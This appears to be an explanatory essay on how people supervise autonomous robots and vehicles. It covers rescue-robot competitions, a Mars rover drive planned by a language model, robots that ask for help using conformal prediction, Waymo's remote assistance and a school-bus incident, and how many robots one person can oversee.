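|---|---|---|---|---|
| 03:02 | Spot D02 | 240 s | Enter a narrow cave corridor | Success |
| 21:54 | Spot D01 | 598 s | Get through fog in a tunnel | Success |
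| 35:04 | Husky H02 | 24 s | Keep it from leaving the course | Success |
| 39:24 | Spot D02 | 200 s | Go down some stairs | Failed because the link kept dropping |
| 49:40 | Husky H01 | 21 s | Keep it from leaving the course | Success |

The supervisor gave only two other kinds of command, telling one Husky to drop two communication beacons and, while driving Spot D01 through the fog, telling it three times to return home.

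Biggie and colleagues describe this as minimal intervention, and they report that none of the five periods of driving happened because the route planner failed. But these periods took 18 minutes and the launches nearly 3 more, so the supervisor was acting as an operator for about 21 of the 60 minutes. While the supervisor, the only person in charge, was busy driving during the failed attempt on the stairs, the other Spot slipped on a rock and fell. There is no evidence in the log that a more attentive supervisor could have prevented the fall.

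The long drive through the fog was probably worth it. According to the paper's text, the team scored six objects from that drive and two from the cave corridor. A table in the same paper swaps these numbers, but the text fits the scoring times better, since the team scored six objects between minutes 28 and 39.

For about the remaining 39 minutes, the supervisor watched live video from the two Spots, checked the robots' reports and submitted finds to the judges. The supervisor went through 21 reports to score six of the visible objects. Ten of the reports were false alarms and five were duplicates. In the last five minutes, the supervisor looked through stored pictures and found a helmet that everyone had missed.

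The team scored 18 objects and came third. Eleven came straight from the robots' reports, and two more needed their positions corrected. The supervisor spotted the other five in the video or stored pictures after the robots' detectors had missed them. The team had added that video only at the final event, when it noticed spare bandwidth. Without it, those five objects would probably have gone unscored, because an empty list of reports looks the same whether a corridor is empty or the detector has failed. A supervisor who gives a robot an open-ended goal therefore has to know what its sensors tend to miss, and even then she may not have time to look for it. The robots passed six more objects without reporting them, and the supervisor had received information about three of these but missed it because of her workload.

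### Approval after each step

In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025), a robot tightens the bolt on a clamp that joins two pipes, and a person checks the result of every step. The robot approaches the bolt, identifies its position, fits a driver over it, tightens it to a set torque, turns the driver back slightly to free it, and withdraws. After each check, the person lets the robot continue, orders a repeat or takes over by hand.

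To approve a step, the supervisor must know what a good result looks like and what the next step needs from it. Some bad results are hard to recognise until the robot acts on them. In one test, the researchers gave the robot a bolt position that was 4.26 cm off and assumed the person would miss the error at the checkpoint. The camera then showed the driver heading for the wrong place, and the person stopped the robot and finished fitting the driver by hand. The test shows that someone can recover from a bad approval, but it doesn't measure how often people give one, because the researchers built in the mistake. They also simulated the vision system, so its real error rate is unknown.

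Other errors can go undetected at all six checkpoints. For example, the person judges the finished joint by the torque reading and by eye, but a joint can reach the right torque and still leak. The robot would then mark the job complete, and only a separate leak test would reveal the fault.

Operators can also miss information that is on the screen. In another 20 trials, the researchers treated the bolt driver as broken, and one experienced operator tightened the bolt by moving the arm remotely. Nineteen trials succeeded. In the other, the robot collided with itself without the operator noticing, although the screen showed its full posture. This operator needed between 3 and 10 seconds to take over, and a less practised person would probably need longer.

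Physical safeguards can limit the damage from a bad approval even if nobody notices the mistake. When researchers deliberately misaligned a robot arm's driver with the bolt, a controller that let the arm yield on contact cut the average peak force from 163 to 50 newtons. The rigid controller triggered a safety stop in all 20 of its trials, and the yielding one triggered none.

A hundred bolts would need 600 approvals, enough to risk the complacency that Petersen and von Stryk warn of. The supervisor also can't make small adjustments while a step is running. If the driver is slightly crooked, the supervisor has to stop the robot and take full control.

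### Planning a drive on Mars

Approving each step of a rover's drive on Mars would take far too long. A signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars (Buntz, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*, 2026), so a question and its answer take 8 to 48 minutes. On 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 246 metres in two and a half hours. Stopping for approval every ten metres would have added about 3 to 20 hours of waiting, even with an uninterrupted link.

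People approve the Perseverance rover's whole drive before it starts. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), human drivers normally study the terrain and the rover's condition, then sketch a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. At each waypoint, the rover starts a new set of instructions. Between waypoints, its navigation software maps the ground with stereo cameras and steers around obstacles. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that this software has driven most of the rover's journey.

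Perseverance also makes some scheduling decisions on the spot, to waste less time and energy (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026). NASA added the software for this in late 2023, and *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) puts the gain in scientific productivity at more than 10%. But the people who approve a day's work can no longer be sure exactly when the rover will do each part of it.

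Supervisors of a Mars rover need to know what the ground is like and what the rover can handle by itself. They are most likely to miss hazards that don't show up in its pictures, such as soft sand that looks flat and safe. The Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

### Plans written by a language model

The drive on 10 December and another of 210 metres two days earlier were the first on another planet to follow a route planned by generative AI. JPL's engineers gave Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, orbital images, slope data and information from years of rover driving. The model identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and wrote a route with waypoints in the rover's command language.

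JPL says engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything to Mars. Its announcement presents the route as made "without the input of human route planners" and mentions no human edits. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Ground-level pictures, which the model had not received, showed sand ripples more clearly on either side of a narrow corridor, and the engineers divided the route more finely there. Anthropic's admission of human corrections is more believable because the company has an interest in making its model look good.

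The simulation and the human review served different purposes. JPL says the simulation checked that the commands were compatible with the rover's software, and Anthropic adds that it predicted the rover's position and hazards along the way. But a simulation can only predict hazards that appear in its terrain data. The drivers improved the route because they had better pictures of the ground than the model that planned it. If they had seen only the material the model used, they might have accepted its route unchanged.

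Anthropic also reports the engineers' estimate that this method will halve route-planning time. Two successful drives can't confirm that estimate, and they are even weaker evidence of how often a reviewer would miss a dangerous waypoint.

Mars rover drivers are experts who can plan a route without the model. Spoken or written instructions also appeal to people who lack that expertise and are less able to check the result. Suppose a supervisor tells a rover, "Bring back the samples from the north side, but stay off the soft ground." The software has to decide which samples she means, where the north side ends and how soft is too soft. It also has to choose a speed and an order of collection, which she never mentioned.

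*OrbitTAMP* (2026) describes a system for planning how one spacecraft approaches another. The system turns a command in ordinary language into a partial mission description, and successive layers of planning software fill in the rest. Any such system can produce a valid plan from a value the supervisor would have rejected, and she is unlikely to notice if the screen shows only the finished route. It would help to mark which values came from her command and which the software supplied.

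A language model can also help the supervisor review a plan. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a system in which a conventional planner chooses the route and a language model explains it to people who don't know how the planner works. The planner uses maps of how deep ice might lie and the range of speeds the rover might manage, so the reasons for a detour may not be obvious from the route. An explanation could show the supervisor which assumption to check. But it could also be fluent and wrong, and someone who can't read the planner's data would have trouble spotting the error.

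## How a robot asks its supervisor for help

A supervisor who checks a plan or watches a screen has to find the robot's mistakes herself. Alternatively, the robot can stop and call her when it may be about to make a mistake. She can do other work until then, and when it calls, she knows which robot needs help and roughly why. The hard part is getting the robot to call at the right moments.

If the supervisor is the one who notices problems, the robot only has to show her what is happening and needs no information about its own limits. Team MARBLE's supervisor found five objects in video and stored pictures where the robots had reported nothing. A robot that calls for help also needs a measure of its own uncertainty that rises when it is likely to be wrong.

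Some problems are easy to detect. If a gripper closes all the way, it is empty, and if the wheels turn while the camera picture stays the same, the robot is probably stuck. Both problems stop the job, which gives the software a clear signal to call the supervisor. A mistake that lets the job continue gives no such signal. Suppose a kitchen robot's vision software labels a metal bowl as plastic, with a high confidence score. The robot can pick up the bowl and put it in the microwave without any step failing, and the mistake won't show until somebody turns the microwave on.

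Engineers call a robot "confidently wrong" when it needs help but doesn't ask because the score that should trigger the request is mistaken. The supervisor can't distinguish its silence from that of a robot that is doing well.

### When a question is worth its cost

A robot that called at every slight doubt would miss fewer problems, but the supervisor would be back to approving nearly every step. Instead, the robot can make the same cost comparison that a designer makes when deciding which tasks to leave with the supervisor, but case by case. It should ask when

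p × E > A + q × E

where p is the chance that the robot makes an error if it acts alone, q is the chance of an error after it asks, E is the cost of an error and A is the cost of asking. The left side is the expected cost of acting alone, and the right side is the expected cost of asking.

Suppose a robot acting alone errs with probability p = 0.05, an error causes a loss of E = 1,000, and asking the supervisor causes a loss of A = 10. If the supervisor errs with probability q = 0.01, the expected loss is 50 from acting alone and 20 from asking, so the robot should ask. If q is 0.045, the expected loss from asking is 55, so the robot should act alone. The two options are equal at q = 0.04, so asking isn't worthwhile when the supervisor is only slightly more reliable than the robot.

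The term q includes the supervisor's own error rate, as well as the chance that she misreads the picture, that she misunderstands the question, or that the situation changes before her answer arrives. The term A also varies, because a call is more disruptive when she is driving another robot through fog than when she is idle.

The robot can only use its own estimate of p, so the rule is only as good as that estimate. If the true chance of an error is 0.05 but the robot estimates 0.005, it will compare 5 with 20 and carry on instead of asking. The scores that a language model gives its answers are not reliable estimates, and answers scored 0.9 may be right more or less often than nine times out of ten.

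### Conformal prediction in KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with a system called KnowNo. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cut-off by comparing a model's scores with known correct answers. The paper's opening example is a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

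The language model first writes four possible next steps, which the software labels A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here", then has the model choose a letter and records the probability it gives each one. The probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, and scoring letters avoids this problem.

Before the robot starts work, people collect example situations like those it will meet and mark the correct option in each. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones. For each example i, the software calculates

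κᵢ = 1 − fᵢ

where fᵢ is the score that the model gave to the correct option. A high κ means that the model thought the right answer was unlikely. The software sorts the 400 values from lowest to highest and takes one of them as the cut-off, k. For a target success rate of 85%, it takes the value in position 401 × 0.85, rounded up, which is the 341st.

When the robot meets a new situation, the software keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − k. If k is 0.9, it keeps every option that scores 0.1 or more. Suppose the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35. The software keeps both, so the robot asks the person which one to use. If the plastic bowl scores 0.95, no other option can reach 0.1, so the robot uses the plastic bowl without asking.

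The method works because, if the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its κ is equally likely to have any rank among the 401 values. The chance that it ranks within the first 341 is therefore at least 341/401, or about 85%. When it does, the software has kept the correct option, so the robot either carries it out or offers it to the person. For a job with several steps, Ren and colleagues gave each example the score of its worst step, so that the guarantee would cover the whole job.

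The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor, because poor scores lead to a looser cut-off and more questions. In scenarios set in an office kitchen, the system asked for help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 model and 86% with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E.

But the guarantee is an average over many situations. With a target of 85%, up to 15% of situations may still go wrong, and in some of these the only option above the cut-off will be a wrong one, so the robot will act without asking. Calibration limits how often this happens, but it can't identify the situations in which it does.

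The tests with real robots show how much help this can take. In one, an arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, but its model was given only some of them. The target success rate was 75%, and the robot succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. In the kitchen test, 87% of the plans were correct, which met the target of 85%, but only 76% of the tasks succeeded. The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes that the robot can carry it out.

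KnowNo also assumes that the person always answers correctly, so it leaves out the human part of q in the asking rule. It leaves out E as well, because it counts putting a toy doughnut in the wrong place and putting a metal bowl in the microwave as one failure each. A designer who cares about the difference has to set a stricter target for the dangerous tasks.

### Fewer questions, and better timed

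Later researchers tried to get the same reliability with fewer questions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) used a small language model to plan for a simulated agent that moved keys, balls and boxes around a grid. Before training on the task, the model gave a high score to a wrong action in every test question. To meet a 95% target, calibration had to keep all six possible actions every time, so the agent asked for help at every step.

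Ordinary training on the task reduced help requests to 12.7% of steps. Wang and colleagues then added a penalty during training for cases where both the right action and a wrong one were above the cut-off. The penalty reduced requests to 9.7% of steps and raised the share of missions that needed no help from 41.2% to 49.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the model better at the task. With a stricter target of 96%, the penalty reduced requests only from 14.4% to 13.3%.

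Both of these systems ask for help choosing between named actions. A robot can also choose the right action but carry it out badly. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in simulation, using robot models that look up recorded demonstrations as they work. A robot might find a good demonstration of putting a bowl on a cabinet and still move the bowl away from it.

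In one study, researchers trained a separate predictor to estimate how far the robot's next movement would be from an expert's. The robot asks for help when the estimate exceeds a threshold. The training included misleading demonstrations, such as ones from the wrong task, so that the predictor could learn when these led to bad movements. Because the predictor learns from the robot's actual errors instead of relying on the robot's confidence, it can catch some of the mistakes the robot makes confidently. It may not recognise kinds of error that were absent from its training.

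To set the threshold, Liu and colleagues ran complete tasks with many candidate values and counted the failures. If the allowed failure rate is 20% and there are 200 trial tasks, a threshold that produces 40 failures is right at the limit and might exceed it next time. The software therefore accepts a threshold only if it produces so few failures that luck is an unlikely explanation. Among the accepted thresholds, it picks the one that led to the fewest requests for help.

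| Robot model | Success without help | Success with help | Decision points at which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% |
| π0-FAST | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% |

These are averages over four groups of tasks. The robots met their targets in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task group, and in the other they reached 78.9% against a target of 80%. The strongest model asked for help most often, probably because the researchers set it the highest targets.

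The timing of the requests mattered. When π0-FAST asked equally often but at random moments, its success rate rose only from 62.8% to 65.5%. Liu and colleagues also tried using the model's hesitation between movements as the signal to ask. This raised the success rate to 70.2%, but the robot had to ask at 59.1% of decision points.

These results are far from a practical workload for a human supervisor. On the group of long tasks, π0-FAST asked for help at 66.3% of decision points and still failed more often than it succeeded. The "expert" that answered was another trained robot model, which was available immediately and could not tire. A person who had to supply the movement at half of all decision points would be operating the robot rather than supervising it. The robot stored the corrections as new demonstrations, which reduced later requests, but each update changed its behaviour, so the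 researchers had to set the threshold again each time.

### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxis already call people for help on public roads. The industry defines this help, called remote assistance, as information or advice that a distant person gives to a vehicle that is driving itself. The definition appears in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

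The vehicle contacts a remote assistant when it can't proceed or its software has low confidence about how to proceed. It may send a specific question, and the assistant also receives information about the scene. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, quotes a letter in which the robotaxi company Zoox refers to "visual or audio information". The assistant can approve a proposed action, clarify what something is or offer guidance. NTSB investigators report that after a Waymo vehicle hit a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, causing minor injuries, an assistant called the emergency services and later gave the vehicle directions to the kerb.

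Answering an automated vehicle's question about the scene is much like confirming a rescue robot's guess that it has found a victim. The assistant generally doesn't steer, brake or accelerate. The automated driving system remains in charge of driving and determines how to use the answer. If it can't reach an assistant in time, several companies' vehicles are supposed to enter a minimal risk condition, which means coming to a stable stop, usually at the side of the road.

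Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can also take control of a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h). A person who does this is acting as an operator.

US Senator Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox in February 2026. All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote assistants help their vehicles. Markey reasonably argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, but a low number would be hard to interpret, because a company can reduce requests either by building a more capable vehicle or by letting the vehicle act on weaker evidence. To tell these apart, outsiders would also need to know how often vehicles make mistakes without asking for help and how often assistants give wrong answers.

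The companies disclosed more about their remote assistants' qualifications. Only Waymo had assistants overseas, in the Philippines. According to Markey's office, overseas staff make up half of Waymo's remote assistants and must hold a local driving licence but not a US one. At Motional, all assistants held a US licence except a few who couldn't get one because of a physical disability. Markey's office considers a US licence a basic requirement because the exam tests the rules of the road. That seems reasonable for questions that depend on traffic law, though a licence doesn't show that someone can judge a scene quickly from a camera picture.

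### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. The road has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. The bus was in the right-hand westbound lane with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals and stay stopped. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

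An empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way, in the left eastbound through lane, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo vehicle sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed in the eastbound lane to its right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo vehicle then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, without a crash.

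The vehicle had detected what might be a stopped school bus, stopped and called a person, as a well-designed system should. It made the illegal manoeuvre after the assistant answered "No". NTSB investigators have not yet determined why the assistant gave that answer, and their preliminary account doesn't include what the assistant could see.

The wording of the question may have contributed. "No" could mean that the vehicle ahead wasn't a school bus, that it was a school bus with its signals off, or that the assistant couldn't see any signals in the picture. Only the first two are reasons to drive on. Two separate questions, each with "can't tell" as a possible answer, would have distinguished these meanings. KnowNo's option E similarly lets the person reject all the robot's suggestions.

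The asking rule also suggests a different design. While the vehicle was stopped, an unnecessary wait would have delayed some traffic, but a wrong "No" could have led it to hit a child. A company could therefore keep the vehicle stopped on one assistant's "Yes" but require a second person or the vehicle's own sensors to confirm a "No" before the vehicle moves. This would sometimes leave a robotaxi blocking a lane beside an ordinary parked bus.

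### Whether vehicles reject unsafe advice

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo made a weaker promise, writing that its system "can also reject" suggestions if it determines that this is appropriate.

In Austin, the system didn't reject the advice. Markey's office says that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance, and it does, although one case can't show how often the safeguard fails. More generally, a vehicle can reject an answer only if it has good evidence against it. It has that evidence if an assistant tells it to move forward and its sensors detect a person in the way. But it asks about a bus's signals because its software is uncertain about them, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. The companies'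 claim is therefore much more believable for advice that would cause an immediate collision than for the questions that vehicles send to people.

Senator Markey's office also asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection meant the assistant saw an outdated picture. A missing licence seems an unlikely explanation, because the assistant was in Michigan and the senator's findings about licences concern Waymo's overseas staff. An outdated picture is possible, but the NTSB has published nothing to confirm it.

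Waymo vehicles had passed school buses before, for a different reason. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, attributes these cases to a software release deployed widely in mid-September 2025. Some vehicles stopped for a bus, wrongly concluded that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way. The report doesn't mention any requests for help. If there were none, these vehicles were confidently wrong, and no assistant had a chance to correct them. Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street.

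On 9 November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether that update was an adequate fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The inquiry is supposed to establish what caused the later incidents. Until it does, nobody outside the company can say how many followed a wrong answer from a person rather than a wrong decision by the software.

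The NTSB has not published final findings either. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the agency added another incident, from 25 March 2026, to its investigation. When the investigation began in January, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* said it could take 12 to 14 months, which would mean a result in early 2027. Any recommendations will be non-binding.

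Some precautions don't depend on anyone answering a question correctly. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while its school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the company could also have put safety drivers in the vehicles or used bus-tracking data to keep them away from school buses. Each measure would have meant some lost business or inconvenience for Waymo, but would have protected children even when a vehicle was confidently wrong or an assistant misread the scene.

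## How many robots one person can supervise

A robot that calls for help can't continue until someone is free to answer. A supervisor with one robot is usually free, but each added robot makes it more likely that she will be busy when another calls. Researchers have tried to work out how many robots she can supervise before the time they spend waiting cancels the benefit of adding another.

### Fan-out

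Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can keep working at once. It depends on neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot works acceptably without human attention, and interaction time (IT), which is how long a person must attend to the robot before leaving it alone again.

Suppose a robot works alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. While it works, the supervisor has time to attend to five other robots for 2 minutes each. When she finishes with the fifth, the first one needs her again. She can therefore keep six robots working:

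fan-out = NT / IT + 1 = 10 / 2 + 1 = 6

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* measures a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work effectively without a person's attention. The paper also measures how much of a person's attention one robot demands. A robot that needs 2 minutes of attention in every 12 demands one-sixth of a person's attention, so six such robots take up all of it.

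Halving the interaction time to 1 minute raises the fan-out to 11, and so does doubling the neglect time to 20 minutes. A clearer screen can therefore raise the fan-out as much as a more capable robot can. But neglect time also depends on what counts as acceptable work. If a plant starts accepting blurred gauge pictures, its inspection robot can be left alone for longer, which raises the fan-out without improving anything. Olsen and Goodrich rule this out by aiming to reduce interaction effort without making the work less effective.

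Interaction time is hard to measure directly, because the person spends much of it reading a screen and thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measure fan-out and the time a robot stays active, and calculate interaction effort from these. If the robot keeps working while the person attends to it, its active time is NT + IT, and fan-out is that time divided by IT. For example, if someone keeps four robots going and each stays active for 12 minutes at a time, each interaction takes about 3 minutes.

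Fong, Kaber and colleagues, in *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of an operator who spends 5 minutes entering a route that a robot then follows for an hour. The fan-out formula gives 13 robots for this operator. They also point out that military drones such as the Predator each needed many people. The formula can't describe that case, because its result is never less than 1.

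### Why the real number is lower

Six robots fit the supervisor's time only if they need her one after another, exactly on schedule. Real robots get stuck at irregular intervals, and some problems take longer to fix than others. If both times vary randomly around the same averages (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution), standard queueing theory gives these results:

| | Four robots | Six robots |
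|---|---|---|
| Share of time the supervisor is busy | 60% | 81% |
| Average wait before she attends to a robot | 1.3 min | 2.8 min |
| Robots working unattended, on average | 3.0 | 4.0 |

With six robots, the supervisor is idle about a fifth of the time, yet on average more than one robot is waiting for her. The fifth and sixth robots together add only about one robot's worth of unattended work. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo's simulation of several operators sharing independent robots also suggested that people may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

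The supervisor also has to rebuild her situation awareness each time she switches robots. Situation awareness is her knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. If rebuilding it takes a minute, each interaction lasts 3 minutes instead of 2, and the formula's limit falls from 6 robots to 4.3, even before any robot waits in a queue. She may also fail to notice that a robot needs her, which adds to the time it waits. Mary Cummings and her colleagues extended the fan-out equation to include waits that occur because the person is busy with another robot, has a backlog of decisions or has lost situation awareness.

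How much a wait for the supervisor matters depends on what the robot does in the meantime. A robotaxi that pulls over while it waits may lose only time, but a drone with a few minutes of battery left could run out of power before the supervisor responds.

The number of robots one person can supervise also depends on the robots' design. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use a robot's tolerance of neglect to work out how its autonomy and interface affect the time a person has for other robots. Crandall and Cummings also ask when the level of autonomy should change. A supervisor with six robots might manage a sudden problem with one if the other five could switch to slower, safer work until she was free.

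### One commander and a swarm of about 100

A supervisor can also save time by giving one order to a whole group. If 2 minutes of attention keeps a group of ten robots busy for the next 10 minutes, the same formula allows six groups, or 60 robots. This works only while all the robots in a group need the same instruction.

DARPA's OFFSET programme tested this kind of control on swarms of small drones and wheeled robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one team at the programme's final exercise, held in November 2021 at a US Army training site built to resemble a town. Their paper, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, answers "Yes!" The robots searched for printed tags that stood for things such as enemies, explosives and useful information. Some tags put a robot out of action until a "medic" revived it.

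The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, but could not see the robots directly. The team wrote a plan before each mission, and the commander launched it in phases. The commander could also order a "tactic", such as surveying a building, and let the software choose suitable robots nearby.

Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, along with the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software used these measurements to estimate the commander's workload on a 100-point scale, with 60 or more counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates, or about 3%, were in the overload range.

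Overload was much more common on 16 November, when official visitors watched the first 35 minutes. Under the plan, a large part of the swarm set out at once, and many robots blocked one another's paths. Robots can often clear these blockages themselves, so commanders usually wait. This time the commander stepped in early to get the swarm moving, and had to work out which robots were blocked and which were out of action. During the visit, 70 of 432 estimates (16%) showed overload, compared with 57 of 1,216 (5%) afterwards. The commander also reported much higher stress while the visitors were there, so the number of robots was probably not the only cause of the overload.

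The longest overload, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when few robots were doing anything. The mobile network had kept failing, and the commander was trying to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles through a malfunctioning system. Later in that shift, the commander launched real drones in strong wind, and some soon began falling from the sky. The display was receiving no data from them, so the commander had to restore the connection before trying to recall the drones of that type, about six minutes after the launch. The number of robots per person is a poor measure of workload at such a moment, because a single fault can take more attention than dozens of working robots.

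The study shows that one person can direct a very large swarm, but there are several reasons not to read it as a fan-out of 100:

- The commander on 16 November sent out 103 different vehicles over the whole shift, but only after the team had added 30 simulated ones to its 91 real ones. On the last day the team sent out 110, some of them simulated, but two commanders shared the work.
- Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week. A newly trained person would probably find it harder.
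- Other people changed batteries, watched for safety, revived drones and ran the software that passed on orders. A colleague also told the commander which parts of the plan and which tactics to issue, so the commander wasn't doing all of a supervisor's work.
- The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the estimates of visual workload came from a model of a different task. And a low workload estimate doesn't show that the commander noticed everything that mattered.

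Four of the 12 shifts also took place in a hotel conference room with simulated robots only, because of rain.

The number of robots one person can supervise also depends on the kind of robot. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that in earlier research workload rose with the number of ground robots, which have to deal with kerbs and other barriers. Drones often meet fewer obstacles, and they made up 81 of the 91 real vehicles on 16 November. In the Subterranean Challenge, by contrast, one supervisor with four ground robots spent about a third of the hour driving them. Adams calls the swarm result a "first step" towards the data that large delivery fleets would need, according to The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*.

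### Sharing robots between several people

When there are too many robots for one person to supervise, a team can assign each member a fixed set or let everyone draw from a common pool. Gao, Cummings and Solovey compared the two in a simulated search-and-rescue task with 24 robots. They also tested an alert for operators who spent too long on one robot, which either suggested switching to another or forced the switch.

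When supervisors share a group of robots, no robot has to wait for one person while another sits idle. Experiments with teams that controlled many robots also favour shared authority. But the person who answers may know nothing about the robot's last ten minutes and have to spend time finding out. Two people may also act on the same problem, or each may assume that the other is dealing with it.

On the last day, OFFSET's two commanders divided the town into east and west. Neither could see the other's orders until they were sent. Near the end, both were sending robots to the east side and had to coordinate aloud. The commander whose workload the researchers recorded stayed below the overload level throughout, but a single shift isn't enough to tell whether dividing the town was the reason.

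### Seventy assistants and 3,000 robotaxis

Waymo uses a pool of remote assistants. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, the company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That works out to about 43 vehicles per assistant. Futurism printed a similar figure, 41, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* described the assistants as "overseeing" the fleet.

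Waymo's assistants don't continuously monitor any vehicle, so a ratio of 43 vehicles per person doesn't mean that each person watches 43 cars. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey (2026), an assistant answers one vehicle's request, usually within seconds, and is then available to any other vehicle. Each assistant may handle only the types of request they have qualified for. The 70 also include the Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, the police and towing. Some of the 3,000 vehicles will be charging or parked at any moment.

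The ratio limits how much help the vehicles can be getting. Seventy people have 4,200 minutes of attention to give in an hour, or 1.4 minutes per vehicle if the whole fleet is out. Futurism is therefore right that the figures support Waymo's claim that its software does nearly all the driving. But the figures don't measure how important the help is, since the assistant in Austin needed only one word to send a vehicle past a school bus.

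They also don't show how often vehicles request help, a figure Waymo keeps secret. Waymo says in its letter that requests per mile have fallen and that vehicles resolve a "vast majority" of requests before anyone answers. It also says it plans staffing based on the number of requests by city and time of day.

### When many vehicles ask at once

The request rate matters more than the ratio of vehicles to assistants. For example, if all 3,000 vehicles are on the road, all 70 assistants answer routine requests, each answer takes one minute, and every vehicle waits for its answer, the assistants can answer 4,200 requests an hour.

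| Each vehicle asks | Requests per hour | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Once every two hours | 1,500 | 36% |
| Once an hour | 3,000 | 71% |
| Six times an hour | 18,000 | 429% |

At six requests an hour per vehicle, a fleet of 3,000 would make 13,800 more requests an hour than the assistants can answer if every vehicle kept driving. But a waiting vehicle makes no new requests, so the queue levels off. The assistants complete 70 answers a minute, and each vehicle they release drives for 10 minutes before it asks again. That leaves 700 vehicles driving, 70 getting an answer and 2,230, about three-quarters of the fleet, stopped and waiting for about 32 minutes each.

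If only 50 of the 70 assistants answer routine requests, the wait rises to 49 minutes. If all 70 answer each request in 15 seconds instead of a minute, the wait falls to about half a minute. Vehicles that resolve their own questions would shorten it further. These rates are invented, and Waymo's real ones may be very different, but a system that copes easily on a normal day can fail within minutes when every vehicle meets the same problem.

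San Francisco's robotaxis had the same problem on 20 December 2025. A fire at a PG&E substation cut electricity to about a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Police directed traffic at some junctions, and the city's emergency managers advised people to stay at home. Videos showed Waymo vehicles stuck at junctions with their hazard lights on.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send a person a request to confirm that it is safe to go. On the day of a power outage, the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. Requests spiked and a backlog formed, and some vehicles waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused its service, had vehicles pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It resumed service a day later.

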